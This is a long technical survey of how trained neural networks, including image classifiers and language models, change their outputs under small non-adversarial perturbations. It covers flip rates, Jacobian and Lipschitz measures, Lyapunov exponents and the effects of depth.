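# Non-adversarial input sensitivity in trained neural networks and its relation to adversarial robustness

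## What does it mean for a network to be sensitive when nobody is attacking it?

Input sensitivity is how much a trained neural network's output changes when its input changes slightly. Image classifiers, language models and systems that combine the two are all sensitive to some degree, sometimes enough to give different answers to two inputs that look the same to a person. The best-known examples come from attacks, where somebody computes a small change to cause a mistake, but this also happens when nobody is attacking the network.

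Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, took two photographs of a water bottle about a second apart, with a phone that nobody touched between the shots. The photographs look identical to the naked eye, but MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, labeled one "water bottle" and the other "bubble". The network's weights were the same both times, so the change in label came entirely from tiny differences between the photographs.

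### The network as a function

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and the network is a function in the ordinary mathematical sense. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, write the simplest kind as

$$\Phi = T_{L+1}\circ\sigma\circ T_L\circ\cdots\circ\sigma\circ T_0,$$

where each $T$ multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on every entry separately. Language models contain other kinds of step, but they too turn a list of numbers into a list of scores. (Many chat systems then pick words partly at random from those scores. That randomness sits on top of the function, and experimenters usually switch it off.)

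A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels enters as a list $x$ of 150,528 numbers. Out come scores $F_1(x),\dots,F_C(x)$, one for each class, and the answer $f(x)$ is the class with the highest score. A perturbation is a small change $\delta$ that turns the input $x$ into $x+\delta$, whatever its origin. Two norms commonly measure its size:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

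The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line length of a change, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. The two can differ greatly for the same change. With pixel values between 0 and 1, adding 0.01 to every value of the image gives an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.01 and an $\ell_2$ norm of about 3.9. Switching a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 for both norms.

Neither norm matches how large a change looks to a person. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) shows a perturbation of $\ell_2$ norm 19 that replaces a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same norm leaves the goldfinch in place. Shifting a picture sideways by two pixels is barely visible but can have a large norm, because every sharp edge moves to new pixels. Rewording a question has no natural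 norm, so researchers who work with text usually specify a set of acceptable rewordings instead.

How easily a perturbation can change the answer depends on the margin, the gap between the winning score and the runner-up:

$$m(x)=F_{f(x)}(x)-\max_{j\neq f(x)}F_j(x).$$

If a perturbation moves no score by more than $\epsilon$, the top score falls by at most $\epsilon$ and the runner-up rises by at most $\epsilon$, so the label cannot change as long as the margin $m(x)$ is greater than $2\epsilon$. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) prove this and a matching rule for probabilities in *Same Text, Different Prediction*. For example, scores of 5.0 and 4.2 have a margin of 0.8, so the label cannot change if each score moves by less than 0.4. A larger movement may still leave the label unchanged, for instance if both scores rise together.

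Many changed answers are near ties, but some involve a large shift in confidence. Cidon and colleagues found that on most of the unstable photographs the network had low confidence in either answer, though a noticeable group of outliers got high confidence on one phone and low confidence on another. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that answers questions about pictures, whether an image contained two monarch butterflies. It answered yes. After a two-pixel shift to the left, it answered no, and the probability of "yes" fell by a large amount.

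Scores can also change a great deal while the label stays the same. Kasa and colleagues trained 180 text classifiers and reran them on the same texts with the same weights, changing only how the computer carried out the calculation. Some of these changes altered almost no labels but shifted class probabilities by tens of percentage points. Whether this matters depends on how the output is used. A filter that blocks a message when the probability of abuse exceeds 0.9 will block it at 0.95 but not at 0.6, even though "abuse" is the top label both times.

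### Three questions about one function

For a given network and image, we can ask whether a particular change, such as saving the file as a JPEG at quality 85, alters the answer. We can also ask how likely a random perturbation, such as sensor noise, is to alter it, or whether there is a perturbation up to some size that does.

The first question has a yes-or-no answer for each image. The flip rate of that change is the share of images for which the answer is yes.

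For random changes, let $\omega$ be the probability distribution that produces the perturbations. Probabilistic robustness at $x$ is the probability that the answer survives:

$$\mathrm{PR}(x)=\Pr_{\delta\sim\omega}\big[f(x+\delta)=f(x)\big].$$

Adversarial robustness covers the worst case. A network $f$ is robust at an input $x$, for a size limit $\gamma$, if $f(x+\delta)=f(x)$ for every perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|\le\gamma$. The score at $x$ is 1 if this holds and 0 if even one perturbation within the limit changes the output.

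*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents the two definitions together. It compares the network's answer on the perturbed input with the correct label, so an input that the network already gets wrong scores zero for adversarial robustness. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) instead compares the answer on the perturbed input with the network's answer on the original input, whether or not that answer was correct. Its example is an insurer whose model has rejected a customer. The correct decision may be unknown, but the insurer would still like to show that the model would also have rejected the customer if the data had been slightly different.

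If $\omega$ only produces perturbations within the size limit, adversarial robustness cannot exceed probabilistic robustness. When no perturbation within the limit changes the network's answer, random ones cannot change it either, so both equal 1. When at least one does, adversarial robustness is 0, while probabilistic robustness can be anywhere from 0 to 1. For example, if one random perturbation in a million changes the answer for an image, its probabilistic robustness is 0.999999 and its adversarial robustness is 0.

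Wang and colleagues also connect the two by letting $\omega$ vary over a set of admissible distributions and taking the lowest probability that any of them gives. An unrestricted set includes distributions that put all their weight on a single perturbation, so the lowest probability drops to the adversarial value. Similarly, a fixed change such as the JPEG conversion is a random change whose distribution has only one outcome. The three questions therefore concern the same function but differ in how freely the perturbation can be chosen.

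Which question to ask is partly a practical matter. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for probabilistic robustness, argues that many applications only need the risk to stay under an acceptable threshold. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) recommends robustness to most perturbations as a compromise between accurate but brittle networks and overly conservative ones. The weakness of probabilistic robustness is that it depends on $\omega$. Wang and colleagues point out that people rarely know the real distribution, and that most papers use bell-shaped or uniform noise only as an illustration. A robustness probability of 0.999 under the wrong distribution may therefore be a poor guide to how a network handles images from a camera in the rain.

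Testing perturbations, however many, shows only how the network responds to the ones tested. A certificate is a guarantee, computed for a given network and input, that covers a whole set of perturbations. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a radius, meaning that no perturbation with a norm up to that size changes the answer. The method that takes the least computation uses the Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest factor by which the score function can enlarge the distance between any two inputs. In the $\ell_2$ norm the radius is $m(x)/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$, where $m(x)$ is the margin, so a margin of 0.8 with $L=1$ gives about 0.57. This is a worst-case certificate. A probabilistic certificate is weaker, guaranteeing only that the chance of a changed answer under a stated distribution is below a stated level. Both kinds concern stability rather than correctness,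 and Brau and colleagues note that if the network is confidently wrong at $x$, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong nearby. A network may also be very stable even if nobody has a way to prove it.

### What "non-adversarial" refers to

"Non-adversarial" describes where a perturbation comes from. The network receives only $x+\delta$, with no information about how $\delta$ arose, so the term does not name a separate property of the network.

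Definitions of an adversarial example differ on whether an attacker is required. Tramèr and colleagues start from a broad definition in which an attacker designs the input to fool the model. Petersen and Zech instead require that two inputs, $x$ and $x'$, be closer than a stated distance and have the same true class, and that the classifier be right on $x$ and wrong on $x'$. These conditions don't involve an attacker, so for a suitable distance limit, the "bubble" photograph of the water bottle counts as an adversarial example even though it came from an idle phone. Brau and colleagues keep the word "attack" because it is short, but state that their mathematics doesn't require intent.

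The origin of a perturbation still matters in practice because it affects which perturbations the network receives. An attacker can search for the one direction in which the network's answer changes. Sensor noise doesn't depend on the network's weights, and Brau and colleagues observe that worst-case perturbations, though easy to compute, rarely occur by chance unless they are large. Other researchers had proposed scoring the robustness of a single prediction by the distance to the nearest input with a different answer. That distance doesn't account for how likely a non-adversarial error is to produce such an input, so Scher and Trügler ask users to model the errors that actually occur in their application.

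### Where ordinary perturbations come from

Most of them enter between the world and the network, in steps that nobody thinks of as changing the input:

- Sensor noise. Every photograph has some. Wang and colleagues note that it can depend on the scene, with more noise in dark regions and more motion blur on faster objects.
- Processing inside the camera, which turns raw sensor readings into a picture. Cidon and colleagues converted the same raw photographs with two different programs, as a stand-in for two phones' processors, and about 14% of the images got a right answer from one version and a wrong answer from the other.
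- Compression. In the same experiments, accuracy at three JPEG quality settings was 54.0%, 54.3% and 54.5%, which looks like nothing at all. Yet 7.6% of the images were right at one setting and wrong at another. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) varied JPEG quality within a range where people can hardly see a difference, and the ranking of models on a test of depth perception still moved considerably.
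- Resizing and small shifts of the frame, down to a single pixel. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that shrinking images to 0.9 of their size changed the answer on 8% of them for GPT-4o and 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both models from 2024 or early 2025.
- Rewording. The butterfly question also got a "no" on the unshifted image when it became "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?"
- Rounding. This one perturbs the calculation and leaves the input alone. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum.

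Rounding a network's numbers often leaves its answers unchanged. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) converted trained models to run on other software, and none of the 34 conversions that strictly kept 32-bit numbers changed any answers. Conversion to 8-bit integers rounds more coarsely and needs a small sample of inputs to set the scale of the numbers. Two 8-bit versions of the image classifier ResNet-50, which differed only in the 256 inputs used to set this scale, gave different answers on 3.44% of images. Cidon and colleagues found no evidence that the phones' processors or operating systems were a significant source of instability.

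### Neighbouring problems, and sensitivity that a network needs

The term "non-adversarial robustness" is sometimes used for more than input sensitivity. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) includes traffic signs under heavy snow, when the network was trained on pictures from a place where it rarely snows, and the gradual drift of data as social behaviour changes. These are distribution shifts, in which the whole population of inputs moves away from the training data, and the usual concern is how much accuracy falls on the new population. Input sensitivity concerns a single input and its close neighbours. Scher and Trügler concede that the two cannot be separated completely, but a network that generalizes well is not automatically stable on individual inputs.

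Training is also sensitive to the seed, a number that controls its random choices, so changing the seed produces a different network. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with two training runs of one language model that both reach 60% accuracy, though their individual predictions overlap on only 20% of cases. This is a difference between two networks given the same input, so it is separate from input sensitivity, which is how much a single network's output changes when its input changes.

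A network also needs some sensitivity to small changes, or it could not tell similar inputs apart. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) described how networks can fail by reacting to irrelevant changes or by ignoring meaningful ones. Tramèr and colleagues illustrated the second failure with handwritten digits. Changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but an overly stable network still classifies the image as a 3.

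They then tested a network with a worst-case certificate. For 87% of test images, the certificate guaranteed the correct answer under any perturbation of $\ell_\infty$ norm up to 0.4. The researchers altered digits by hand within that limit until people read them as different digits. The network agreed with the human labellers on these images 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but the limit allowed changes large enough to turn one digit into another.

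In language, an even smaller change of this kind is adding the word "not". *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) used language models to negate questions about pictures, and 20 vision-language models performed substantially worse on the negated versions. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) found that such models often did no better than chance on captions and searches containing a negation. Newer models may well do better. Still, a paraphrase can replace most of the words in a question without changing the correct answer, while adding one "not" should reverse it, so the size of a change alone doesn't determine how a network should respond. Tramèr and colleagues prove more generally that constructing a distance measure that always puts inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes is as hard as constructing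 a perfect classifier.

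## How is input sensitivity measured?

Some measures perturb the input and compare the outputs, while others use the network's derivatives to predict the effect of many small perturbations at once. Two measures can rank the same pair of networks in opposite orders, so a sensitivity value is hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it.

### Direct tests

The simplest test applies a chosen change to $n$ inputs and counts how often the answer changes. If $x_i'$ is the perturbed version of $x_i$, the flip rate is

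$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i')\neq f(x_i)\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree. The test costs two runs of the network per input. It needs neither correct labels nor access to the weights, and it works for rewordings as well as for images.

Comparing accuracy before and after the change can't replace the flip rate, because gains and losses can cancel, as they nearly did across the JPEG settings that Cidon and colleagues tested. The flip rate still needs to be reported with accuracy, since a network that gives every image the same label has a flip rate of zero. It also counts a switch between two nearly tied labels the same as a switch from one confident prediction to another, and it misses changes in probability that don't change the label.

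The mean absolute change in probability covers that last case. Most classifiers turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_j=e^{F_j}/\sum_k e^{F_k}$. Writing $c_i=f(x_i)$ for the original answer, the measure is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|p_{c_i}(x_i')-p_{c_i}(x_i)\big|.$$

Measuring the mean change in probability requires the same two runs as the flip rate, but the mean can be small even when a few changes are large. Suppose the probability moves by 0.01 on each of 100 images, or falls from 1 to 0 on one image and does not change on the other 99. The mean change is 0.01 in both cases, but the flip rate is probably zero in the first and 1% in the second.

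Neither measure covers untested perturbations. Estimates from random perturbations also have sampling error, so a true flip rate of about 0.3% can still produce zero flips in 1,000 independent draws. Measuring much rarer flips requires special methods.

### The Jacobian

The Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives $J_{ij}=\partial F_i/\partial x_j$, so each entry gives the rate at which one score changes with one input value. For a small perturbation $\delta$, $F(x+\delta)\approx F(x)+J(x)\,\delta$.

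Suppose $\delta$ is Gaussian noise, with independent entries of mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected product $\mathbb{E}[\delta_j\delta_k]$ is then $\sigma^2$ when $j=k$ and zero otherwise, which removes all the cross terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\|_2^2\;\approx\;\sum_i\sum_{j,k}J_{ij}J_{ik}\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_j\delta_k]\;=\;\sigma^2\sum_{i,j}J_{ij}^2\;=\;\sigma^2\|J(x)\|_F^2.$$

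The last quantity is the squared Frobenius norm, so the Frobenius norm measures average sensitivity to noise. The spectral norm $\|J\|_2$, the largest value of $\|J\delta\|_2/\|\delta\|_2$ over all directions, is the largest local gain.

Suppose a toy network has two inputs, two outputs and no nonlinearity, with layers $W_1=\mathrm{diag}(3,\,0.1)$ and $W_2=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,10)$. Its Jacobian is $J=W_2W_1=\mathrm{diag}(3,\,1)$, which has a squared Frobenius norm of 10. Noise with $\sigma=0.01$ has a root-mean-square length of about 0.014 and changes the output by about 0.032, so the typical gain is 2.2, while the largest gain is 3. The difference between typical and largest gain can be far wider for images, which have many thousands of dimensions.

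Jacobians take a lot of computation for large networks. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the Jacobian at each image has 1,000 by 150,528 entries. Khromov and Singh (2023) estimate in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* that evaluating it on all 1.2 million training images takes almost as much computation as training the network once.

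The Jacobian also describes a network only near a single input. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so makes the network linear within separate regions of input space. Within a region the Jacobian predicts output changes exactly, but it can change abruptly at the border with the next region. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, therefore also counted how many borders an image crosses as it is shifted sideways. The count depended strongly on the number of neurons, which made it a poor way to compare networks of different sizes.

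### One direction at a time

Often only one direction matters, such as the difference between two versions of the same sentence inside a language model. The directional condition number measures the gain along a direction $v$ of length 1:

$$\kappa(x,v)=\|J(x)\,v\|_2\;\approx\;\frac{\|F(x+\epsilon v)-F(x)\|_2}{\epsilon}.$$

The approximation on the right needs only two runs of the network, however large the Jacobian is, but it measures sensitivity in only one direction.

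If $\epsilon$ is too large, the network's curvature distorts the estimate, and if it is too small, rounding error dominates. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, measured Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, on the prompt "The capital of France is". They perturbed the numbers that represent the words and recorded the model's last internal state before it scores possible next words. The Jacobian's spectral norm, which is the highest gain in any direction, was 615. Yet a single estimate was above 900 because dividing by a tiny $\epsilon$ magnified rounding error. Averaging ten runs with slight extra noise brought the estimate down to about 600.

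When the steps were smaller still, most left the output unchanged and a few made it jump, so the median gain was zero while the mean was in the millions. These figures describe how the program behaves on a computer and no longer estimate a derivative.

The directional number is absolute, so it depends on units. Storing pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides every derivative by 255, even though the images are the same. *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints* (2023) instead uses a condition number, the largest ratio of the proportional change in the output to the proportional change in the input. To first order, this is $\|J(x)\|_2\,\|x\|_2/\|F(x)\|_2$. In the toy network at $x=(1,1)$, it is about 1.3.

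### Growth per layer

Lyapunov exponents come from chaos theory, where they measure how fast two nearly identical starting states drift apart, as in weather forecasting. The standard definition takes a limit over infinitely many steps. A network has a small, fixed number of layers, so *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out that only finite-time exponents make sense across its depth. For $K$ layers the largest one is

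$$\lambda(x)=\frac{1}{K}\ln\|J(x)\|_2 .$$

If $\lambda$ is positive, some small perturbation grows by an average factor of $e^{\lambda}$ per layer, and if it is negative, all small perturbations shrink. In the toy network, $\lambda=\tfrac12\ln 3\approx 0.55$. Calculating $\lambda$ takes about as much computation as the spectral norm, since the only extra steps are a logarithm and a division.

In *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, Kent (2022) followed 32 perturbed images through ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier. The differences caused by the perturbations grew by a factor of about 747 between input and output, or $\ln(747)/18 \approx 0.368$ per layer. Kent had searched for perturbations that change the output a lot, so this factor does not measure how ordinary noise grows. It also differs from the spectral norm because the distances are averaged per entry.

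Exponents are hard to compare between networks of different depth. Kent's overall growth factor, an average over many images and perturbation sizes, was 781 for ResNet18 and 847 for ResNet152, which has more than eight times as many layers. Dividing the natural logarithm of each factor by depth gives exponents of about 0.37 and 0.04, so the deeper network appears much less sensitive per layer even though it amplifies perturbations slightly more in total.

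### The Lipschitz constant

All the derivative measures so far apply at one input. The Lipschitz constant covers every input at once:

$$L=\sup_{x\neq y}\frac{\|F(x)-F(y)\|_2}{\|x-y\|_2}=\sup_x\|J(x)\|_2 ,$$

where the supremum is the largest value or, if there is none, the smallest number that no value exceeds. The second equality holds for differentiable networks, and a version of it holds for ReLU networks.

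Computing $L$ exactly is impractical for most networks. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that the problem is NP-hard even with two layers, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. According to *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020), even a good approximation is hard to compute when distances are measured in the $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm.

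An upper bound is much easier. If one function enlarges distances by at most $a$ and the next by at most $b$, the two together enlarge them by at most $ab$. Since ReLU never increases a distance, this gives

$$L\le\|W_1\|_2\,\|W_2\|_2\cdots\|W_K\|_2 .$$

The calculation requires only one spectral norm per layer. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes the usual shortcut, power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction the matrix stretches most.

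In the toy network the layer norms are 3 and 10, so the product bound is 30, but the true Lipschitz constant is 3. The first layer stretches the first coordinate most and the second layer stretches the second most, so no single perturbation is stretched by the full factor in both layers. The bound can also change when the weights change but the function doesn't. If we move a factor of 10 on the second coordinate from $W_2$ to $W_1$, the layers become $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(1,1)$, and the bound falls to 3. If we instead move a factor of 100 from $W_1$ to $W_2$ in the original weights, the bound rises to 3,000.

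In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove that such rescaling can make the bound of any ReLU network arbitrarily large. They also give a more extreme case, $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x)$ followed by $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y)$. The product bound is a million, yet $z$ is always zero because $y$ is never negative.

Tighter bounds take more computation. LipSDP, the best-known method, uses semidefinite programming, a kind of optimization over matrices, but *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that the problem it must solve grows with the network's depth. Kuang and colleagues computed several bounds for a three-layer network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The plain product gave a bound of 26.78. Searching for the best rescaling gave 21.94 in 31 seconds, and ECLipsE, a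 faster relative of LipSDP, gave 17.88 in nearly five minutes.

For deep networks, the plain product is useless as an estimate. Khromov and Singh compared it with the largest Jacobian norm they found on actual images, which is a lower bound on $L$. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the product was about 40 orders of magnitude larger. They argue that the lower bound is more informative, and a small example with two-dimensional inputs supports this. Its lower bound was 136 and its upper bound 389, while a dense search over a million points found a maximum of 144. They give no upper bound for a vision transformer because its attention layers multiply functions of the input together and have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

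Even a small error in one layer's Lipschitz constant carries through the product. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, show that the softmax function's constant is exactly 1/2, not the 1 used in earlier work, which halves the product bound for a network's probabilities. But even an exact $L$ reflects the most sensitive point in the whole input space, which may be an input that no camera or user would produce.

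### Why a large Jacobian need not change the answer

A perturbation changes the answer only if it eliminates the top score's margin over another score, and a large Jacobian doesn't guarantee that. For example, a network with a single input $t$ and scores $1000t+1$ and $1000t$ has a Jacobian with a spectral norm of about 1,414. But the first score always leads by exactly 1, so the flip rate is zero for any perturbation.

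With two classes, it is enough to follow the difference $\ell(x)$ between the scores. Treating the network as linear near $x$, the distance to the nearest changed answer is about

$$\frac{|\ell(x)|}{\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_2},$$

a formula used by Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*. A difference of 6 with a gradient of length 2 gives a distance of 3. A difference of 0.1 with a gradient of length 0.5 gives 0.2, so the second input is fifteen times closer to a flip despite its smaller gradient. This is an estimate and not a certificate, because the gradient may grow along the way. Near an exact tie, almost anything can flip the answer. Islam and colleagues adjusted an input until two candidate words nearly tied, then tested a grid of points $10^{-10}$ apart, and about 16% of neighbouring points disagreed on which word won.

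Much of the stretching inside a network may never reach its output. Panahi and colleagues constructed a network whose last hidden layer stretches some perturbations by a factor of 2.04 at a point away from the boundary between the classes. Only 0.42 of that lies in the direction the final layer uses. They also trained a small network to keep its hidden stretching near the boundary. Compared with a copy that continued ordinary training, the share of test points with more stretching than the nearest boundary point fell from 19.2% to 0.12%, and accuracy barely changed. So two networks can give nearly the same answers but have very different exponents in their hidden layers.

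Softmax causes the opposite problem, because it can make a sensitive network look stable. With two classes, $p=1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ and

$$\nabla p=p(1-p)\,\nabla\ell .$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a tie and almost zero when the network is confident. Suppose that $\ell=10$ and its gradient has length 100, so the probability is 0.99995. If the gradient of $\ell$ stays the same, a perturbation of size 0.1 in the steepest direction brings $\ell$ down to zero and the probability to one half. This sensitivity shows up in the Jacobian of the scores but not in the Jacobian of the probabilities, because the gradient of the probability has a length of only 0.0045, which suggests that the same perturbation can move the probability by no more than 0.0005.

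In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) found ridges of high Lyapunov exponents along the boundaries between classes. In a 16-layer network trained on MNIST, inputs with higher exponents also had higher error rates. The ridges faded as the layers became wider, so they are not a universal feature of trained classifiers. In *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026) found similar ridges in networks that replace separate layers with a continuous flow. Penalizing large exponents during training lowered the ridges, though the paper tests this only on two-dimensional toy data.

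Panahi and colleagues worked out when such ridges should appear. For two classes whose inputs form equally large, round Gaussian clouds, the exponent of the ideal probabilities peaks exactly on the boundary. If training uses cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the exponent of the ideal score difference is the same everywhere, so in this model the whole ridge comes from the factor $p(1-p)$ that softmax introduces. Storm and colleagues measured exponents in the last hidden layer, before softmax, so this factor cannot explain the ridges they saw. With three classes, the boundary can be a local minimum of the exponent if the third class is nearly as likely as the two that tie.

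### Sensitivity and generalization

Measuring the Jacobian norm requires no labels, so the norm would be useful if it predicted how well a network handles new data. Novak and colleagues tested this on thousands of fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. They varied width, depth, nonlinearity and training method across four image datasets. In most experiments they kept only networks that classified every training image correctly, including 2,160 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They measured the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the output probabilities, averaged over test images.

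Networks with smaller norms generalized better, meaning their accuracy fell less between training and test images. The researchers also compared pairs of networks that differed in a single choice, such as true or random training labels. In each comparison, the choice that improved generalization also tended to lower the norm. On MNIST, they followed paths in input space through three training images. The norm dropped sharply near those images and stayed roughly level along random paths that never came close to real data.

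The link was weaker for single images. Images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some other misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. Saturation explains this, since a network's probability Jacobian is tiny when it is confidently wrong. It also suggests that part of the overall correlation reflects confidence, because less confident networks have a larger factor $p(1-p)$ in their Jacobians and probably make more mistakes.

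Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, repeated the comparison on convolutional networks. They added Gaussian noise to the input and measured the variance of the resulting change in the average score. This variance had a correlation with test loss of 0.65 before softmax and 0.38 after it. The Jacobian norm had correlations of 0.41 and 0.12, and took more than ten times as long to compute. Novak and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the Jacobian predicted test performance better after softmax than before it. The two studies used different kinds of network and different measures of success, so they don't show whether it is better in general to measure sensitivity before or after softmax.

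The noise measure averages the scores before taking the variance, so a rise in one score can cancel a fall in another, even though that kind of change is what flips an answer. The measure also depends on the scale of the scores. Forouzesh and colleagues note that dividing every score by 10 leaves accuracy the same but divides their measure by 100.

Khromov and Singh later found a related pattern in networks of increasing width. As width increases, test error can rise and then fall again, which researchers call double descent, and their lower and upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant followed a similar curve. All of this evidence is correlational, and it concerns accuracy on new images rather than how often a particular perturbation changes a network's answer.

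## Why do trained networks amplify small changes?

The usual explanation is depth, since a small gain in every layer compounds, but depth is not the only cause. Tiny perturbations can change the output of even a random network with few layers, and training adds other sources of sensitivity. Some explanations account for sensitivity to noise, while others account only for sensitivity to perturbations found by deliberate search.

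### Compounding through depth

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a network with $K$ layers is the product of the layers' Jacobians, $J=J_K\cdots J_2J_1$. If every layer lengthens a perturbation by a factor of 1.1, fifty layers lengthen it by a factor of $1.1^{50}\approx 117$, whereas if every layer multiplies it by 0.9, about 0.5% remains at the output. Rounding errors in an early layer grow or shrink in the same way. The layers' largest gains multiply fully only if the direction each layer stretches most comes out aligned with the direction the next layer stretches most, and these directions didn't line up in the toy network.

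### Order and chaos in random networks

*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) calculates the typical gain of a layer before training, using mean-field theory. This method replaces averages over the neurons in a layer with their expected values, and becomes exact as the layers become infinitely wide. Each layer has $N$ neurons, and the weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/N$. The biases, constants added in each layer, have variance $\sigma_b^2$.

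If $\phi$ is the nonlinear function and $h_j$ the value that enters it at neuron $j$, the layer's Jacobian has entries $W_{ij}\,\phi'(h_j)$. For a small random perturbation $u$, the cross terms average to zero and

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Ju\|_2^2=\sum_{i,j}\frac{\sigma_w^2}{N}\,\phi'(h_j)^2u_j^2\;\approx\;\chi_1\|u\|_2^2,\qquad \chi_1=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}z)^2\big].$$

Here $z$ is a standard Gaussian random variable, and $q^*$ is the value at which the mean square of the $h_j$ settles, often after only about four layers.

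The value of $\chi_1$ determines which of two phases a network is in. When it is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, and any two inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers. When it is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, and nearby inputs move apart until they reach a fixed level of dissimilarity. The boundary between the phases, $\chi_1=1$, is called the edge of chaos.

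For ReLU, the slope is 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so $\chi_1=\sigma_w^2/2$. A weight variance of 2.42 gives $\chi_1=1.21$, so the perturbation's length grows by a factor of 1.1 per layer. But a ReLU layer without biases enlarges the whole signal by the same factor on average, so the perturbation stays the same size relative to the signal and the network's answer may well not change. With tanh, which levels off at $-1$ and 1, the signal can't keep growing, and in the chaotic phase the perturbation grows until it is comparable in size to the signal.

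$\chi_1$ also controls the size of the gradients used in training, because they travel back through the same layers. In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) trained networks of many depths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that training worked only when the depth was not much larger than a certain scale. In the ordered phase, this scale is $-1/\ln\chi_1$, or about 9.5 layers for $\chi_1=0.9$. In the chaotic phase, gradients explode. This is a problem for the simplest version of the depth explanation, because it means that the very deep plain networks people manage to train start close to $\chi_1=1$, where a random perturbation hardly grows.

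In networks of ordinary width, the average squared distance over many networks can grow even when most of them shrink perturbations. Suppose each layer multiplies a squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average over many networks stays constant, but in a typical network the squared distance shrinks by 1% every two layers, since $1.1\times0.9=0.99$. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, calculated this effect for tanh networks. At width 64 and $\chi_1=1$, the median squared gradient fell to 0.08 of its starting value over 96 layers, and squared distances between nearby inputs follow the same statistics. Increasing the weight variance by about 0.14 raised the median to 0.83 of its starting value.

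$\chi_1$ averages over random directions, so it predicts how a network responds to noise. A wide, square layer of Gaussian weights with $\sigma_w=1$ and no nonlinearity has a typical gain of 1 but a largest gain of about 2. An attacker can look for the directions with the largest gain, even in a network that does not amplify noise.

### Residual connections and normalization

Most modern networks have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Such a layer computes $x+F(x)$, and its Jacobian is $I+J_F$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. If $F$ is a small correction, each factor in the product of layer Jacobians stays close to $I$. Kuehn and Wöhrer use this form to treat such networks as steps of a continuous flow.

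Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, studied random residual networks without normalization. With tanh, gradients grow roughly like $e^{c\sqrt{K}}$ over $K$ layers, where $c$ is a constant, instead of exponentially in $K$. With ordinary ReLU, growth remains exponential in their main architecture. *Exploding and vanishing gradients in deep neural networks* (2026) proves that in infinitely deep networks with independent random layers, residual connections keep the growth rates closer to those of the identity map, which leaves every perturbation unchanged.

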